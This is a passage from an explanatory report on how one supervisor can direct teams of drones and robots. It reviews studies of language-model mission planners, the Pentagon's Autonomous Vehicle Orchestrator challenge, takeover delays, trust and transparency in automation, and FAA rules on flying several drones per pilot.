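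Typing one sentence saves the supervisor time, but even after a successful mission, sorting through the pictures can take up some of that time. A typical mission sent back 37 pictures, and in a typical wildfire mission only 57 per cent of the pictures showed the fire. At that rate, about 16 of the 37 would be false alarms.

The computing for planning and image checking also took time, a median of 135 to 180 seconds for three drones, depending on the language model. On real drones, some of this would happen during the flight. Five drones flew the fire missions in an average of 363 seconds, compared with 505 for one. The gain was modest because every drone had to fly out to the area and back, and computing time rose by about seven seconds with each extra drone. Beyond two drones, adding another made no significant difference to the total time.

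These simulations had no wind, batteries or obstacles. Sautenkov and colleagues tuned the image checks on the same maps they used for testing. They used one fixed sentence for each kind of incident and never tested one that named a place with a phrase like "across from the school".

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control*, studied how models direct and fly drones after receiving an order. They gave ten models tasks for four simulated drones, such as finding the car with a particular number plate. In one arrangement, a single model saw all four cameras and flew every drone. In the other, the model acted as a commander and wrote an order for each drone in ordinary language, such as "go to the sign at the far left and read it". A separate copy of a faster model then flew each drone, using only four actions: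 move towards a point, turn, pause to think, and declare that it had arrived.

Nine of the ten models did better as commanders than when they flew all four drones themselves. The exception, a small model that the researchers had trained specially to fly, succeeded in 3 per cent of tasks either way. The best commander succeeded in 93 per cent of tasks, compared with 50 per cent when it flew the drones itself. The leading models took about seven seconds to produce a set of four moves. With a separate model for each drone, the team made 29 moves a minute instead of eight. Some smaller models often gave all four drones the same move, although each drone's camera showed a different scene.

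The hardest task was to find three numbers on separate signs, add them up and send a drone into the corridor marked with the total. Only two of the ten commanders succeeded in 80 per cent of these attempts, and none of the others passed 40 per cent. Park and colleagues also tried this task with two small real drones. They tested three commanders on six flights each, which succeeded five times, three times and once. In five of the nine failures, the drones didn't find and read all three numbers. In three, the models misread a number or added wrongly, and in one, the commander found the correct total but no drone reached the corridor.

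The scoring was lenient about false reports. A task counted as a success if any drone correctly declared that it had reached the target, even if others had already declared success at the wrong targets. A rescue coordinator who received four claims to have found the same house would have to check all four.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues tested the largest team of the three studies, with one person supervising 40 simulated robots as they dealt with fires, leaks and casualties at a chemical plant. In an 11-minute mission, the software split 41 tasks into 155 steps and followed every ordering rule. In a harder comparison with other language-model planners, the system completed 96 per cent of tasks, against 76 per cent for the best alternative. The researchers also deployed it on a mixed team of real robots and report similar results.

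The table sets the three studies side by side.

| Study | Team | Success | Delay | Errors | People tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sautenkov and colleagues | 1–5 simulated drones | 96% of missions | 135–180 s of computing per mission with three drones | Incident left off the route, incident overlooked, false alarms | None |
| Park and colleagues, best commander | 4 simulated drones; 2 real ones | 93% of simulated tasks; 5 of 6 real flights | About 2 s between the team's moves | Signs not found or misread, wrong sums | No supervisors |
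| Chen, Zhu and colleagues | 40 simulated robots; a mixed real team | 96% of simulated tasks | About 30 s to respond to a task | Wrong order, wrong steps, wrong robot | Supervisors, in simulation and in the field |

The success rates aren't comparable, because each study set its own tasks and its own standard for success. The first two studies also used written orders, so their results leave out speech recognition errors in a noisy room.

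Chen, Zhu and colleagues report that their system cut the supervisor's interventions by 77 per cent and a measure of physical stress by 49 per cent. They describe what remained as "sparse" confirmation and guidance. But the supervisor took 140 actions in the 11-minute mission, mostly to identify or verify what the robots had seen. That averages about one action every five seconds, which is too frequent for a coordinator who also has to take a call from the hospital.

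Waiting for a plan also takes attention. Suppose the coordinator needs five seconds to speak and ten to check the plan, and the software needs 18 seconds to write the steps, the average in Chen, Zhu and colleagues' simulation. If she waits, the order takes 33 seconds. If she turns to another drone meanwhile and needs ten seconds to reorient herself when she returns, the order takes 25 seconds of her time. Directing a drone by hand took her 30 seconds, so a spoken order saves little time for one drone but much more when it directs six.

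*Chat with UAV* (2025) surveyed 60 people with professional backgrounds in drones or robotics. Some of them compared a language-model system with an ordinary ground control station, and they preferred the language model in three of the four classes of task. Delay made it less attractive for complex, multi-step tasks. The participants watched recorded clips of the tasks, so their preferences don't show whether they could have given clear orders or noticed when the system misread them.

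### The Pentagon's Orchestrator challenge

The largest known test of the idea is a US military competition. In January 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that works with commercial technology companies, launched the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge with the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and the US Navy. According to DIU (2026), up to $100 million was available, and the office expected to make several awards. The orchestrator is software that turns a commander's intent into instructions for vehicles from different makers. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directed the Autonomous Warfare Group, wanted commanders to use "plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" instead of menus and programming.

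Breaking Defense (2026) describes the aim as letting one service member without special training direct a group of vehicles by text or voice. According to NextGen Defense, DIU also asked for haptic (touch) input and required the vehicles to stay within limits set by the person in charge.

The companies compete in increasingly hard stages, and those that fail a stage drop out. *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (2026), a Bloomberg report published in the *Los Angeles Times*, says that the first stage involved only software and that real vehicles would come later. One of the Pentagon's sample orders was "Move all USV pods 5 kilometers east" (a USV is an unmanned surface vessel). The order doesn't specify what to do if a pod meets a sandbank after four kilometres, so the software has to decide whether that pod should stop, go round it or hold up all the others.

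The report also describes OpenAI's part in the challenge, relying mostly on sources Bloomberg didn't name. Two of the successful bids included OpenAI's technology. Two of the sources said it would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions and would not operate the swarm or have authority over targets. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company hadn't entered its own bid, that two of its partners had chosen to use its open-source model, and that its role would be minor. In one bid, the contractor Applied Intuition would provide the interface and Noda AI the software that controls the drones.

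That arrangement follows the second design, with a language model as the translator and other software in control. Several of Bloomberg's sources, including some defence officials, thought it important to limit generative AI to translation. The limit stops the model from inventing a manoeuvre, but the model could still translate an ambiguous order into a clear but wrong one, which the other software would then carry out as written.

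On 19 November 2026, the US Department of War announced that it had advanced the programme and would publish the results when the challenge ends, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). Bloomberg's sources had described a six-month competition, but ten months after the launch it had not finished. ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that evaluators tested the entries live and considered whether each one reduced the operator's workload and could work with a range of vehicles. Those are the right things to measure, but the announcement gives no success rates, workload scores or counts of misunderstood orders, so the programme's progress is not yet evidence that spoken orders work.

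### Speech, maps and gestures

Much of the trouble with "the houses across from the school" would disappear if the coordinator could point at them on a map. She could circle six houses in a second or two, then say what to do there and under what conditions. An instruction like "if nobody answers by three o'clock, send the boat anyway" would be harder to draw.

*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) develops an elaborate version of such a map. The supervisor wears a headset that shows a miniature 3D city with the drones, their routes and the buildings they are inspecting. She can use hand-held controllers to turn and enlarge the city, select a drone, place waypoints for it or fly it by hand while the others continue by themselves. Because the display shows height, she can see whether a drone is above a roof or beside a wall, which is hard to judge from a flat map.

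Six experienced pilots each supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones for seven minutes at a time. The researchers paused each session three times, hid the display and asked the pilot what was happening and what would happen next. The table gives the average results.

| Measure | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the mission's progress (out of 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
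| Awareness of the drones' condition (out of 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Waypoints inspected per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Workload (out of 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |

The pilots kept a fair idea of how the mission was going but lost track of individual drones once the team reached somewhere between 5 and 10. Larger teams still inspected more in total, from about 200 waypoints with 5 drones to about 480 with 15. There were only 532 waypoints to inspect, so the drop in the last column may partly reflect the drones running out of waypoints. One pilot called 5 drones comfortable and 10 "pushing it", and said he would supervise 15 only in a simulator.

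Pilots also had trouble selecting moving drones in crowded areas of the map, so they used a text list to find them. Some wanted a faster way to control the map, such as hand gestures or a touchscreen. Two suggested grouping the drones, for example by building, so that they could monitor and direct a whole group at once, which is close to asking for plays.

Xu and colleagues didn't test speech or compare their map with any other display, so their results can't show which is better. The results do suggest where a spoken order might help. Saying "All drones on the north tower, hold your position" would spare a pilot from selecting five moving dots. But the pilot would first need some other way to learn which drones those were and whether they should stop.

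Speech can also be combined with drawing. The coordinator could circle the six houses on the far bank to show the drones where to go, and say, "Look at the backs of these," to tell them what to do there. Northrop Grumman's team already let its supervisors draw orders for a swarm. In a busy control room, though, the coordinator can't easily talk to her drones while she is talking to a boat crew. The supervisors at Fort Campbell found it disruptive just to have colleagues speak to them.

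### When is a new plan worth the risk?

The usual argument for speech is that nobody has to learn a menu, which is a real advantage for a volunteer who joins the rescue on the second day. But people can also see from a menu what they can ask for, and Miller's planner greyed out the options that were impossible at the time. Without these hints, the volunteer may ask the drones to look through smoke or listen for voices and find out they can't only from the reply or after a useless search.

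The stronger argument for speech is that it could handle a task for which nobody has written a play. If people are drifting downstream on a piece of roof, the coordinator could say, "Two of you stay above that roof, and one of you find somewhere the boat can reach it." Software could turn this into a plan made of actions that engineers have already tested, such as flying to a point, keeping an object in view and hovering. Even if the software takes half a minute and she has to correct it once, this may be faster than steering three drones by hand.

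The same freedom is a disadvantage for routine work. A play gives the coordinator the same kind of search every time, whereas a language model may produce different plans from the same sentence. Sautenkov and colleagues note that outputs vary between runs, but they ran each configuration only once, so their results don't show how much. An engineer can also test a play in wind, with a failed drone and with a lost radio link before anyone relies on it, while a plan composed during the flood can at best be run quickly in a simulator.

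There is little direct evidence on how well supervisors would do with each method. Sautenkov and colleagues plan to study planning time, workload and whether people catch errors, but they will compare typed instructions with manual waypoints. That comparison favors typed instructions because one sentence replaces dozens of clicks, although a play would do the same. A fairer test would give the same people a good playbook and a language model, include some tasks that no play fits and some orders with two possible meanings, and count how often the vehicles did what the person meant.

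Until someone runs that test, it is safer to let people call plays in their own words and to keep composed plans for tasks that no play covers. The coordinator should then see the area on a map and a short description of the method before the drones leave, with any guesses marked. If the plan for the drifting roof works, engineers can test it properly after the flood and add it to the library, so she could call it by name next time.

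## What happens when delegation fails?

Vehicles will sometimes do the wrong thing even when their supervisor has called a sensible play or written a careful policy. The usual safeguard is for the supervisor to take over by hand. This can rescue one vehicle if there is time, but it leaves the others unattended. Designers therefore also have to decide how a vehicle shows that something is wrong, how it requests help, and what it does if nobody responds.

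### How soon does the supervisor notice?

A lost radio link is the quickest failure to notice, because the video freezes. The coordinator can't see what the drone is doing, but she may know when to expect it back. Nickerson and Skiena (2005), in *Attention and Communication*, give the example of a car in a tunnel. They call the time until contact is possible again the "communication distance", which shrinks as the car nears the exit. If the car doesn't come out on time, the distance becomes the time another vehicle needs to turn back and get within radio range. In the flooded district, a drone that passes behind a tower block might be silent for 40 seconds. If it is still silent after 60, the coordinator can send a neighbouring drone to look. If that drone takes two minutes to get there, she finds out what happened three minutes after losing contact.

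Problems caused by interactions between vehicles take longer to spot, because each vehicle may be following its instructions correctly. Suppose every drone has a rule to take over a neighbour's remaining streets if the neighbour turns back early. A headwind sends the first drone home with two streets left. The second drone takes those streets, runs low on power and leaves even more to the third. No drone reports a fault, so the coordinator may not notice the pattern for several minutes, when half the team is flying home at once. In *Trust in Sparse Supervisory Control*, Lange, Verbancsics and colleagues (2013) consider such emergent behaviour likely in any team of cooperating vehicles, even one that doesn't learn.

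A plan that no longer fits the situation can go unnoticed for even longer. Lange and colleagues had seven simulated vehicles patrol a square area for threats, and compared a scripted search pattern with tactics that the software had learned by practice. The two did equally well when threats could appear on any of the four sides, but the learned tactics did significantly better when threats came from only two. When the researchers increased the team to 11 vehicles, the learned tactics missed no threats, while the script did no better than before. The scripted vehicles hadn't broken down or left their routes, so a supervisor who only compared their positions with the plan would have found nothing wrong. The flood coordinator would have the same difficulty if her drones were still searching streets that everyone had left an hour earlier.

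The supervisor may discover a misread order later than any other failure, because the software marks the task as finished. If she tells two drones to "cover" the road that buses are using to evacuate a care home, wanting them to keep watching it, they may photograph it once and leave. She may not learn of the mistake until a driver calls to say that water has reached the road. A gap in a policy or a misheard spoken order can mislead her in the same way.

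Lange and colleagues argue that commanders must be able to recognise when a team's decisions depart from their intent. A common language and education help them do this with human crews. Software shares neither with its supervisor, so the display has to partly make up for their absence. The coordinator could have caught this mistake before the drones took off if the display had shown, next to the order, when the software would mark the task as finished.

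### Can a person take over by hand?

The roboticist Robin Murphy (2019) writes in *Telesystems*, the slides for her robotics textbook, that teleoperation is unlikely to be the fail-safe for most robots, even when the operator can see the robot directly. She describes the "out-of-the-loop" problem, in which someone who has left the work to automation must suddenly control the machine by hand, in circumstances that the automation couldn't handle. In general, the more the machine has been doing, the harder it is for the person to react quickly and correctly.

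Murphy's example is the crash of DarkStar, an American unmanned aircraft. Its satellite link had a seven-second lag, and the pilot's display was better suited to engineers diagnosing faults than to someone flying in real time. The pilot also needed time to switch from monitoring to flying, and according to Murphy, even experts could not have switched in time. A drone flying at 10 metres a second would travel 70 metres in seven seconds, further than the coordinator could allow near a power line.

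Murphy still wants people to be able to drive every robot by hand, for debugging and for retrieving a stranded machine. She objects to counting on manual control as "Plan B" without designing a smooth transfer to it. Autopilots now warn pilots as the aircraft approaches its limits. A drone could likewise stop and hover while it still has room, then show the coordinator the last half-minute of video and its reason for stopping before handing over control.

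Even a smooth takeover takes time. Nickerson and Skiena cite Scholtz, Antonishek and Young's *Evaluation of Operator Interventions in Autonomous Off-Road Driving* (2003), in which interventions averaged 161 seconds. That study used ground vehicles, so we can't infer from it how long a drone pilot would need. Nickerson and Skiena also warn against generalising from one study and accept that better interfaces might shorten the time.

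The figure is still useful for estimating how a long intervention affects a team. Suppose the coordinator has the five drones that filled all her time in the fan-out example, each searching alone for 120 seconds and then needing 30 seconds of attention. One of them now needs her for 161 seconds instead of 30. The other four stop after 30, 60, 90 and 120 seconds. She reaches the first after 161 seconds and the rest at 30-second intervals, so each is idle for 131 seconds, and together they lose almost nine minutes of searching.

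Supervising fewer drones would reduce the total loss, but the others would still stop working, because no drone can search alone for as long as the intervention lasts. The operator loses only time and battery if the idle drones hover safely, but if one of them is drifting towards a wire, she may have to abandon the drone she is flying, which also needs her attention.

Nickerson and Skiena calculate a worse case, in which four cars need help at once and the operator handles them one after another. The last car goes unwatched for three full interventions, or 483 seconds (just over eight minutes). This would be unusual on an ordinary trip. Scholtz (2004), in *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators*, concluded that one person could feasibly control two such vehicles in both arid and wooded terrain. She based this on measured intervention times and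 the time people needed to understand the situation. Long interventions therefore don't rule out supervising more than one vehicle, but these findings don't support a team of ten.

### Planning for interventions

A supervisor can prepare for some takeovers. If cars can drive themselves except at roundabouts, Nickerson and Skiena suggest spacing the cars so that no two reach a roundabout at the same time. They measure the benefit as "effective fan-out", which is the number of cars multiplied by the time one car needs for the trip, divided by the time the whole group needs. If one car needs 10 minutes and a group of four needs 20, the effective fan-out is 4 × 10 ÷ 20, or 2, so one person moves the cars twice as fast as by sending them one at a time.

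The fan-out formula gives an estimate: one divided by the share of the route that a person has to drive. Nickerson and Skiena compared the formula with simulations on random routes:

| Share of route driven by hand | Formula | Cars on different routes | Cars on the same route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.3 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 70% | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

The simulated values are lower because the gaps between roundabouts don't always line up. Real traffic could make the result worse by pushing two cars closer together than planned. If the cars can't stop, the safe method is then to send them one at a time, which removes any gain from supervising several. If they can pull over, each one can wait before a roundabout until the operator is free. The ability to stop safely may therefore matter more than a precise schedule for a team that depends on manual help.

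Handling unexpected problems requires spare operators. Nickerson and Skiena propose that one supervisor watch many vehicles and pass each problem to the next free operator, as a call centre does. Suppose 20 vehicles each need one 161-second intervention an hour. The nearly 54 minutes of work would nearly fill one operator's hour and cause long queues whenever two vehicles stopped together. Two operators would cope much better on average. But a storm that stops one drone is likely to stop several, just as a local emergency can overwhelm a local call centre. Some call centres have a backup in another time zone for this reason. The new operator also has to learn what is happening before taking control, so a pool reduces waiting time more than intervention time.

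The alternative is to give the automation more authority when the supervisor is overloaded. Nickerson and Skiena find this ironic, since complicated situations overload people and the machine would take control just when human judgement may be most valuable. In an extreme emergency, they would rather be able to bring in more people.

A supervisor can step in without taking over the steering. *I call shotgun!* describes a search task in which more than 100 novices worked with a robot. They did better when the robot drove and they helped it than when they drove with the robot's support. They did best when they concentrated on the search and gave the robot only occasional directions. The coordinator might therefore tell a stopped drone to go around by the canal, which takes seconds, and fly it manually only when it can't carry out such an order.

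### Trusting too much or too little

Before she steps in, the coordinator has to judge whether the automation is wrong. Over-reliance means going along with it when she shouldn't. Lange and colleagues distinguish two closely related forms. Complacency is failing to detect a malfunction, while automation bias is following recommendations blindly or doing nothing unless the automation asks for action. If the coordinator sees the evacuation road marked as finished and doesn't check it, she is over-relying on the software.

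Under-reliance means overruling or ignoring automation that would have done better. People did this when they kept redirecting Olsen and Wood's robots too early. Lange and colleagues cite Leli and Filskov's 1984 study of software for diagnosing psychological conditions. The software outperformed clinicians when it worked alone, but accuracy fell when clinicians applied it themselves.

Trusting a planner the right amount overall doesn't prevent this. Suppose a planner offers the coordinator two plans each time, and the first is better in 80 cases out of 100. If she always accepts the first, she gets the better plan 80 times. If she accepts it 80 per cent of the time, matching the planner's record, but can't tell which recommendations are bad, she gets the better plan only 68 times on average. She gets 64 of those by accepting the first plan when it is better and 4 by rejecting it when it is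 worse. To do better than always accepting, she needs information that helps her tell good recommendations from bad ones.

Software that learns its own tactics makes the judgement harder. Lange and colleagues warn that a supervisor may misinterpret correct but unfamiliar behaviour and interrupt it. In their patrol experiment, the learned tactics were neural networks, and even the researchers found the behaviour difficult to interpret. They suggest training such software first to copy a person and then to improve with practice. FALCONET, an earlier system trained this way, performed at least as well as software that learned from practice alone, and kept recognisable traits of the person it had copied. Familiar behaviour would help the coordinator notice when something was out of place, though it could also make her trust a mistake that looked familiar.

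### Reasons, uncertainty and predicted outcomes

Army researchers have studied how much software should reveal about its reasoning, which they call transparency. *Human-Agent Teaming For Effective Multirobot Management* (Barnes, Chen and colleagues, 2016) concludes that a supervisor must be aware of the agent's intent, reasoning and predicted outcomes as well as the surroundings. Predictions should come with some indication of their reliability. The trade publication Military Embedded Systems says the highest of the Army's three levels of transparency includes likely consequences, the chance of success and the uncertainty in those forecasts.

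In the flood, a planner might explain one recommendation as follows:

| Information | What the coordinator reads |
|---|---|
| Intent | Get pictures of the care home within ten minutes, using drone 3. |
| Reasoning | Drone 3 is the nearest one with a thermal camera. The canal route avoids the power line. |
| Predicted outcome | It should arrive in eight minutes and land with six minutes of battery left. |
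| Uncertainty | There is no wind reading over the canal. A headwind could use two more minutes of battery. |

Suppose a supervisor knows from a boat crew that thick smoke is drifting across the canal. She can see from the plan's reasoning that the smoke matters, because the route depends on the canal being clear. If she saw only "Send drone 3", she could approve the plan without realizing that the smoke affects it.

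*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* tested such explanations with people commanding a mixed team of unmanned vehicles. For every mission, an agent recommended a first plan and a second one. To use the agent correctly, participants had to accept the first plan only when it was the better one. Each participant worked with three levels of transparency, so the researchers could compare the same person's results across levels. The paper reports that more transparency improved performance without increasing workload or response time.

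Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2016) also report in *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* that overall team performance rose with transparency in user tests. Participants were better at judging how much to trust the agent, a skill supervisors need to avoid both kinds of error.

These results are encouraging for choosing a plan, but they are less informative about noticing that a plan has gone wrong while it is running, when the supervisor may be on the phone or watching another vehicle. A more detailed explanation might also persuade the coordinator to stop checking. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, treat the amount of information as a possible influence on complacency. The explanation might also take so long to read that she skips it.

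An explanation also can't reveal an error the software hasn't detected, such as a power line missing from its map. Showing which map the software used and how old that map was would help more, because the coordinator could then compare it with reports from people on the ground.

### Can work simply be handed over?

Some of the IHMC researchers who wrote rules for robot teams also raise a deeper objection. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues argue that designers have concentrated too much on which tasks to give a machine and how much freedom it should have. People and machines that work together depend on one another throughout the job, so giving a task to a robot changes the person's work rather than just reducing it. The "substitution myth" is the belief that a machine can replace a person in one task and leave everything else unchanged. Johnson and colleagues say every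 such handover carries a coordination penalty.

Some of this dependence is easy to miss because the task could go ahead without it. A search drone doesn't have to report to the coordinator that water has covered a bridge, but the report would help the boat crew. Johnson and colleagues call this a soft dependency. There is also a monitoring dependency when the boat has to wait for a drone to finish, because someone must watch the drone or the drone must send a message. A play that lists only the search tasks might include neither the bridge report nor a way to know when the drone has finished.

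They looked for such exchanges in a small pilot study. Twelve people worked in teams of two to eight to find coloured blocks in nine rooms and deliver them in a set order. Each player could see only the room they were in. Typically, about 60 per cent of the communication was updates on progress or on where things were. The share grew as the order became more complicated and players depended more on one another. All the players were human, and the researchers don't claim firm conclusions. But the result gives designers a reason to watch how people coordinate a task before writing a play for it.

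A defender of playbooks can reply that good delegation always left the coordinator some control. In Miller's hierarchy, the coordinator can switch between directing a whole search and directing a single drone, and the RoboFlag players did best with that kind of freedom. The objection to a fixed division of work therefore doesn't apply to a flexible playbook.

It doesn't fully answer the point about mutual help. The freedom to step in at any level is of little use if the coordinator doesn't know that she should, and in a simple playbook she has to start the exchange. The vehicle must also be able to use partial help. Johnson and colleagues note that a person can help with navigation only if the navigation software accepts outside guidance. They point to Terrence Fong's "collaborative control", in which a robot asks a person questions while it works. A drone could send a picture and ask, "Is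 this a cable?" The coordinator could answer in a second without taking over the flight. Adding such questions to a playbook would make the two approaches similar, though each question would still take some of her attention.

### What should a vehicle do if nobody answers?

Fong's robots could benefit from an answer to their questions but didn't need one. The same approach is useful for any vehicle that may ask for help, because the supervisor may be busy with another vehicle or out of contact. The vehicle needs a default action and a time at which to take it if no answer comes.

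For the flood drones, the battery determines how long a drone can wait for an answer. An ordinary drone has 25 usable minutes and needs four to reach the search area, four for each street and four to fly home. Suppose it has searched three streets and stops to have the coordinator check whether a dark line ahead is a cable. It has flown for 16 minutes and needs eight more to search the last street and return, so it can wait one minute and still finish. If it skips the last street, it can wait five. If the coordinator were busy elsewhere for 161 seconds, the drone would lose the street but still get home safely. The software should show her both deadlines so that she can decide whether a quick answer is worth an interruption.

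The safest action depends on the vehicle and its surroundings. A car can often pull over, but not in a narrow tunnel. A drone can hover until its battery runs low, and then it has to land or go home. If a drone loses contact for a few seconds behind a building, carrying on may be the best choice. A vehicle shouldn't treat the coordinator's silence as approval for an action she can't undo, such as dropping a life jacket.

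A default that is safe for one vehicle may be unsafe for a team. If the radio network fails and every drone flies home, they may all arrive over the sports ground together, just as vehicles crowded the launch area at Fort Campbell. The drones need different heights and landing times. A drone that relays messages for others also needs a different default. Nickerson and Skiena show how cars in a tunnel can stay in touch with a dispatcher through one car outside. If that car drives away because it has received no orders for a while, the cars in the tunnel lose their connection.

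When contact returns, the coordinator needs to know what the drones did without her. A drone that gave up its last street should report this and put the street back on the search list. If it doesn't, the default will have brought the drone home safely, but she will believe that someone has checked the houses on that street.

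## How far has practice moved, and what do the rules allow?

At the end of 2026, supervising several vehicles at once is routine in two civilian industries. Some drone-delivery companies in the United States have special permission for one pilot to supervise several aircraft, and driverless taxis carry passengers while remote staff provide guidance when the cars need it. Military use has mostly been limited to demonstrations.

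### One pilot, one drone

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates most commercial flights by drones under 55 pounds (25 kg) through a set of rules called Part 107. Section 107.35 allows each pilot to fly only one small drone at a time, according to the FAA's *ASHub Waiver Instructions*. The full wording, reproduced in Rupprecht Law's *Section 107.35 Operation of multiple small unmanned aircraft*, bars anyone from working the controls, acting as remote pilot in command or serving as visual observer for more than one unmanned aircraft at once. The remote pilot in command is directly responsible for the flight, and a visual observer helps the pilot by watching the aircraft.

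The flood coordinator would therefore break Part 107 by supervising five drones alone, even if autopilots did the steering, because the rule limits how many aircraft one person can be responsible for at once. She would need five pilots or a waiver, which is FAA permission to depart from a rule if the applicant can show that the flights will still be safe.

The FAA waives its drone rules individually. Its *Part 107 Waivers* page lists flying several drones with one pilot separately from flying a drone out of sight. A rescue service allowed to fly one drone out of sight therefore needs a separate waiver before the same pilot can fly two at once.

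Delivery companies need permission to fly beyond the pilot's sight and to fly more than one aircraft per pilot, and they often need other permissions too. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* issued to Zipline in 2025 covers both. An earlier waiver for Zipline's deliveries also covers flights over people. Wing has had permission to fly several aircraft per pilot under waivers from 2023 and 2024, and the 2024 waiver also relaxes a speed limit.

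These waivers authorise the operation of "more than one" aircraft, which shows that the FAA accepts the arrangement but not how many aircraft each pilot may have. Wing's workload experiment does not provide an approved ratio either, because its 76 aircraft were simulated and the limit of 200 per pilot was a simulator setting.

One FAA waiver lets a single remote pilot fly up to 50 small drones. The drones must be the make and model named in the application, have redundant flight controls and radio links, and stay inside an agreed area. They may fly up to 200 feet, or 400 feet if the operator has filed a notice to other pilots. The crew must have the size and specialists described in the application, so the single pilot may be working with several other people. These conditions suit identical aircraft flying a prepared routine in one place, such as a light show, and give little indication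 of how many deliveries one person could supervise across a city.

### Conditions on delivery flights

Permission to fly a delivery fleet comes with many conditions besides a limit on numbers. Zipline's approval for its Sparrow drone carries 95, according to FreightWaves' *Zipline secures key operational approval for drone package deliveries*. The company must keep the aircraft below 400 feet, maintain a list of every component and submit a plan for avoiding collisions at each location. Its pilots must steer the drone well clear of crewed aircraft and other drones.

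That last duty is hard to carry out by hand for a fleet. Suppose a helicopter crosses an area where 20 drones are flying. If the remote pilot needed ten seconds to redirect each drone, the last would turn more than three minutes after the first alert. A pilot can fulfill this duty for a large fleet only if software handles most of the avoidance and the pilot checks that it works.

Companies can also move the pilot a long way from the aircraft. UPS's drone subsidiary asked the FAA to amend its permission so that pilots could work from a centre in Kentucky while the aircraft flew in North Carolina, Florida and Ohio. Putting pilots in one room makes it easier for them to share the work, though it does not increase the number of aircraft each may fly. The pilots also lose some information, such as the feel of the wind at the launch site, and have to rely on instruments and on people in the other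 states.

When two companies serve the same district, they also have to coordinate their flights. The Robot Report describes operators calling or texting one another about nearby flights, a method that would soon overwhelm people as deliveries increased. The FAA has since authorised Wing and Zipline to keep their aircraft apart using an industry-run traffic system under FAA oversight. A pilot at one company can now let software handle routine conflicts with the other company's drones, although nobody commands both fleets.

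### The proposed rule for flights out of sight

In August 2025, the FAA proposed a general rule, Part 108, to replace many of these individual permissions for flights beyond visual line of sight. Each company would appoint an operations supervisor to manage safety, training and compliance, and flight coordinators to oversee the aircraft and intervene if necessary. Of the two roles, the flight coordinator's is closer to the flood coordinator's. Neither new role would require a pilot's certificate, according to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*.

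The proposal sets no single ratio of aircraft to people. Nilsson (2025), in *The BVLOS Rulemaking*, explains that a company could not assign a flight coordinator more aircraft than that person could safely manage in both normal and emergency conditions, as judged against FAA-approved standards. The FAA would consider each multi-drone plan separately.

This fits the evidence on workload better than a fixed number would, because fleet size did not predict overload well. But the company and the FAA still have to agree on what counts as an emergency. One drone with a failing battery is a much easier test than a storm that sends 40 drones home together. If the company's evidence covers only the failing battery, it will support too high a ratio.

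The proposal does limit the size of some fleets. Companies with smaller or less risky operations could apply for a permit, and those with larger or riskier ones would need a certificate, which involves closer scrutiny and a formal system for managing safety. Nilsson lists a limit of 100 aircraft per company for package delivery under a permit. A company with 100 aircraft in the air might have two flight coordinators or ten, depending on what the FAA accepted.

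Companies would also have to record who was assigned to each flight, and report unplanned landings, lost links, loss of control and malfunctions that took an aircraft somewhere it wasn't allowed to be. With those records, the FAA could check whether these problems become more common as coordinators take on more aircraft. The laboratory studies couldn't answer that question, because they observed a few people for a few hours and serious failures are rare.

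Some companies think the proposed rule would set them back. Zoldi, in *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM*, describes an industry meeting where speakers compared the proposal with their existing waivers. They said it would let one person oversee a fleet in some cases, such as when the system had passed a validation check, but would go back to requiring one supervisor per drone in others, even when the drones flew themselves. Most drone operators there said they would have to stop their current operations. Police, fire services and utilities were especially concerned, since some already run hundreds of drones from central control rooms.

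These speakers stood to gain from looser rules and were trying to influence the FAA before it decided. But their comparison shows a weakness in the one-to-one requirement, which would make a company hire more people without giving them anything useful to do.

In January 2026, the FAA reopened comment on the parts of the proposal covering right of way and how drones detect and avoid other aircraft, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*. On 10 July it sent the final rule to the White House office that reviews federal regulations. Harrison (2026), in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, noted that the rule's contents were not yet public, so nobody outside government could tell whether the FAA had accepted the industry's objections. The review was still under way on 3 December, four days before the deadline, according to Ryan (2026) in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part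 108 Rule*. Until the new rule takes effect, companies need waivers or exemptions. After that, anyone flying under Part 107 would still need a waiver to fly more than one drone at a time.

The European Union also decides case by case, but it first classifies flights by risk. Its 2019 drone regulation puts the simplest flights in an "open" category, where the pilot or an observer has to keep the aircraft in sight. A delivery fleet flying beyond the pilot's view normally falls into the "specific" category. The company assesses the risks and applies to a national aviation authority for an authorisation, unless it holds a certificate that lets it approve its own operations. A European company therefore has to justify its staffing much as an American one does for a waiver, and approval for one network doesn't set a staffing ratio for others.

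### Several supervisors for one fleet

A company with four supervisors and 400 drones could give each supervisor 100 drones or let all four share the whole fleet. NASA researchers call the shared arrangement M:N, for M people and N vehicles. Around 2020 they described the initial goal for small delivery drones as one person for four aircraft, and the long-term goal as four people for 400.

Sharing helps because requests for attention do not arrive evenly. Suppose each of the 400 drones needs a supervisor for 30 seconds about once every four hours. That makes 100 requests an hour, or 25 for each of the four supervisors, which keeps each one busy about 21 per cent of the time. If each supervisor handles only her own 100 drones, about one request in five has to wait, even though her colleagues may be free. If any of the four can answer, about one request in 90 has to wait, according to a standard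 queueing calculation.

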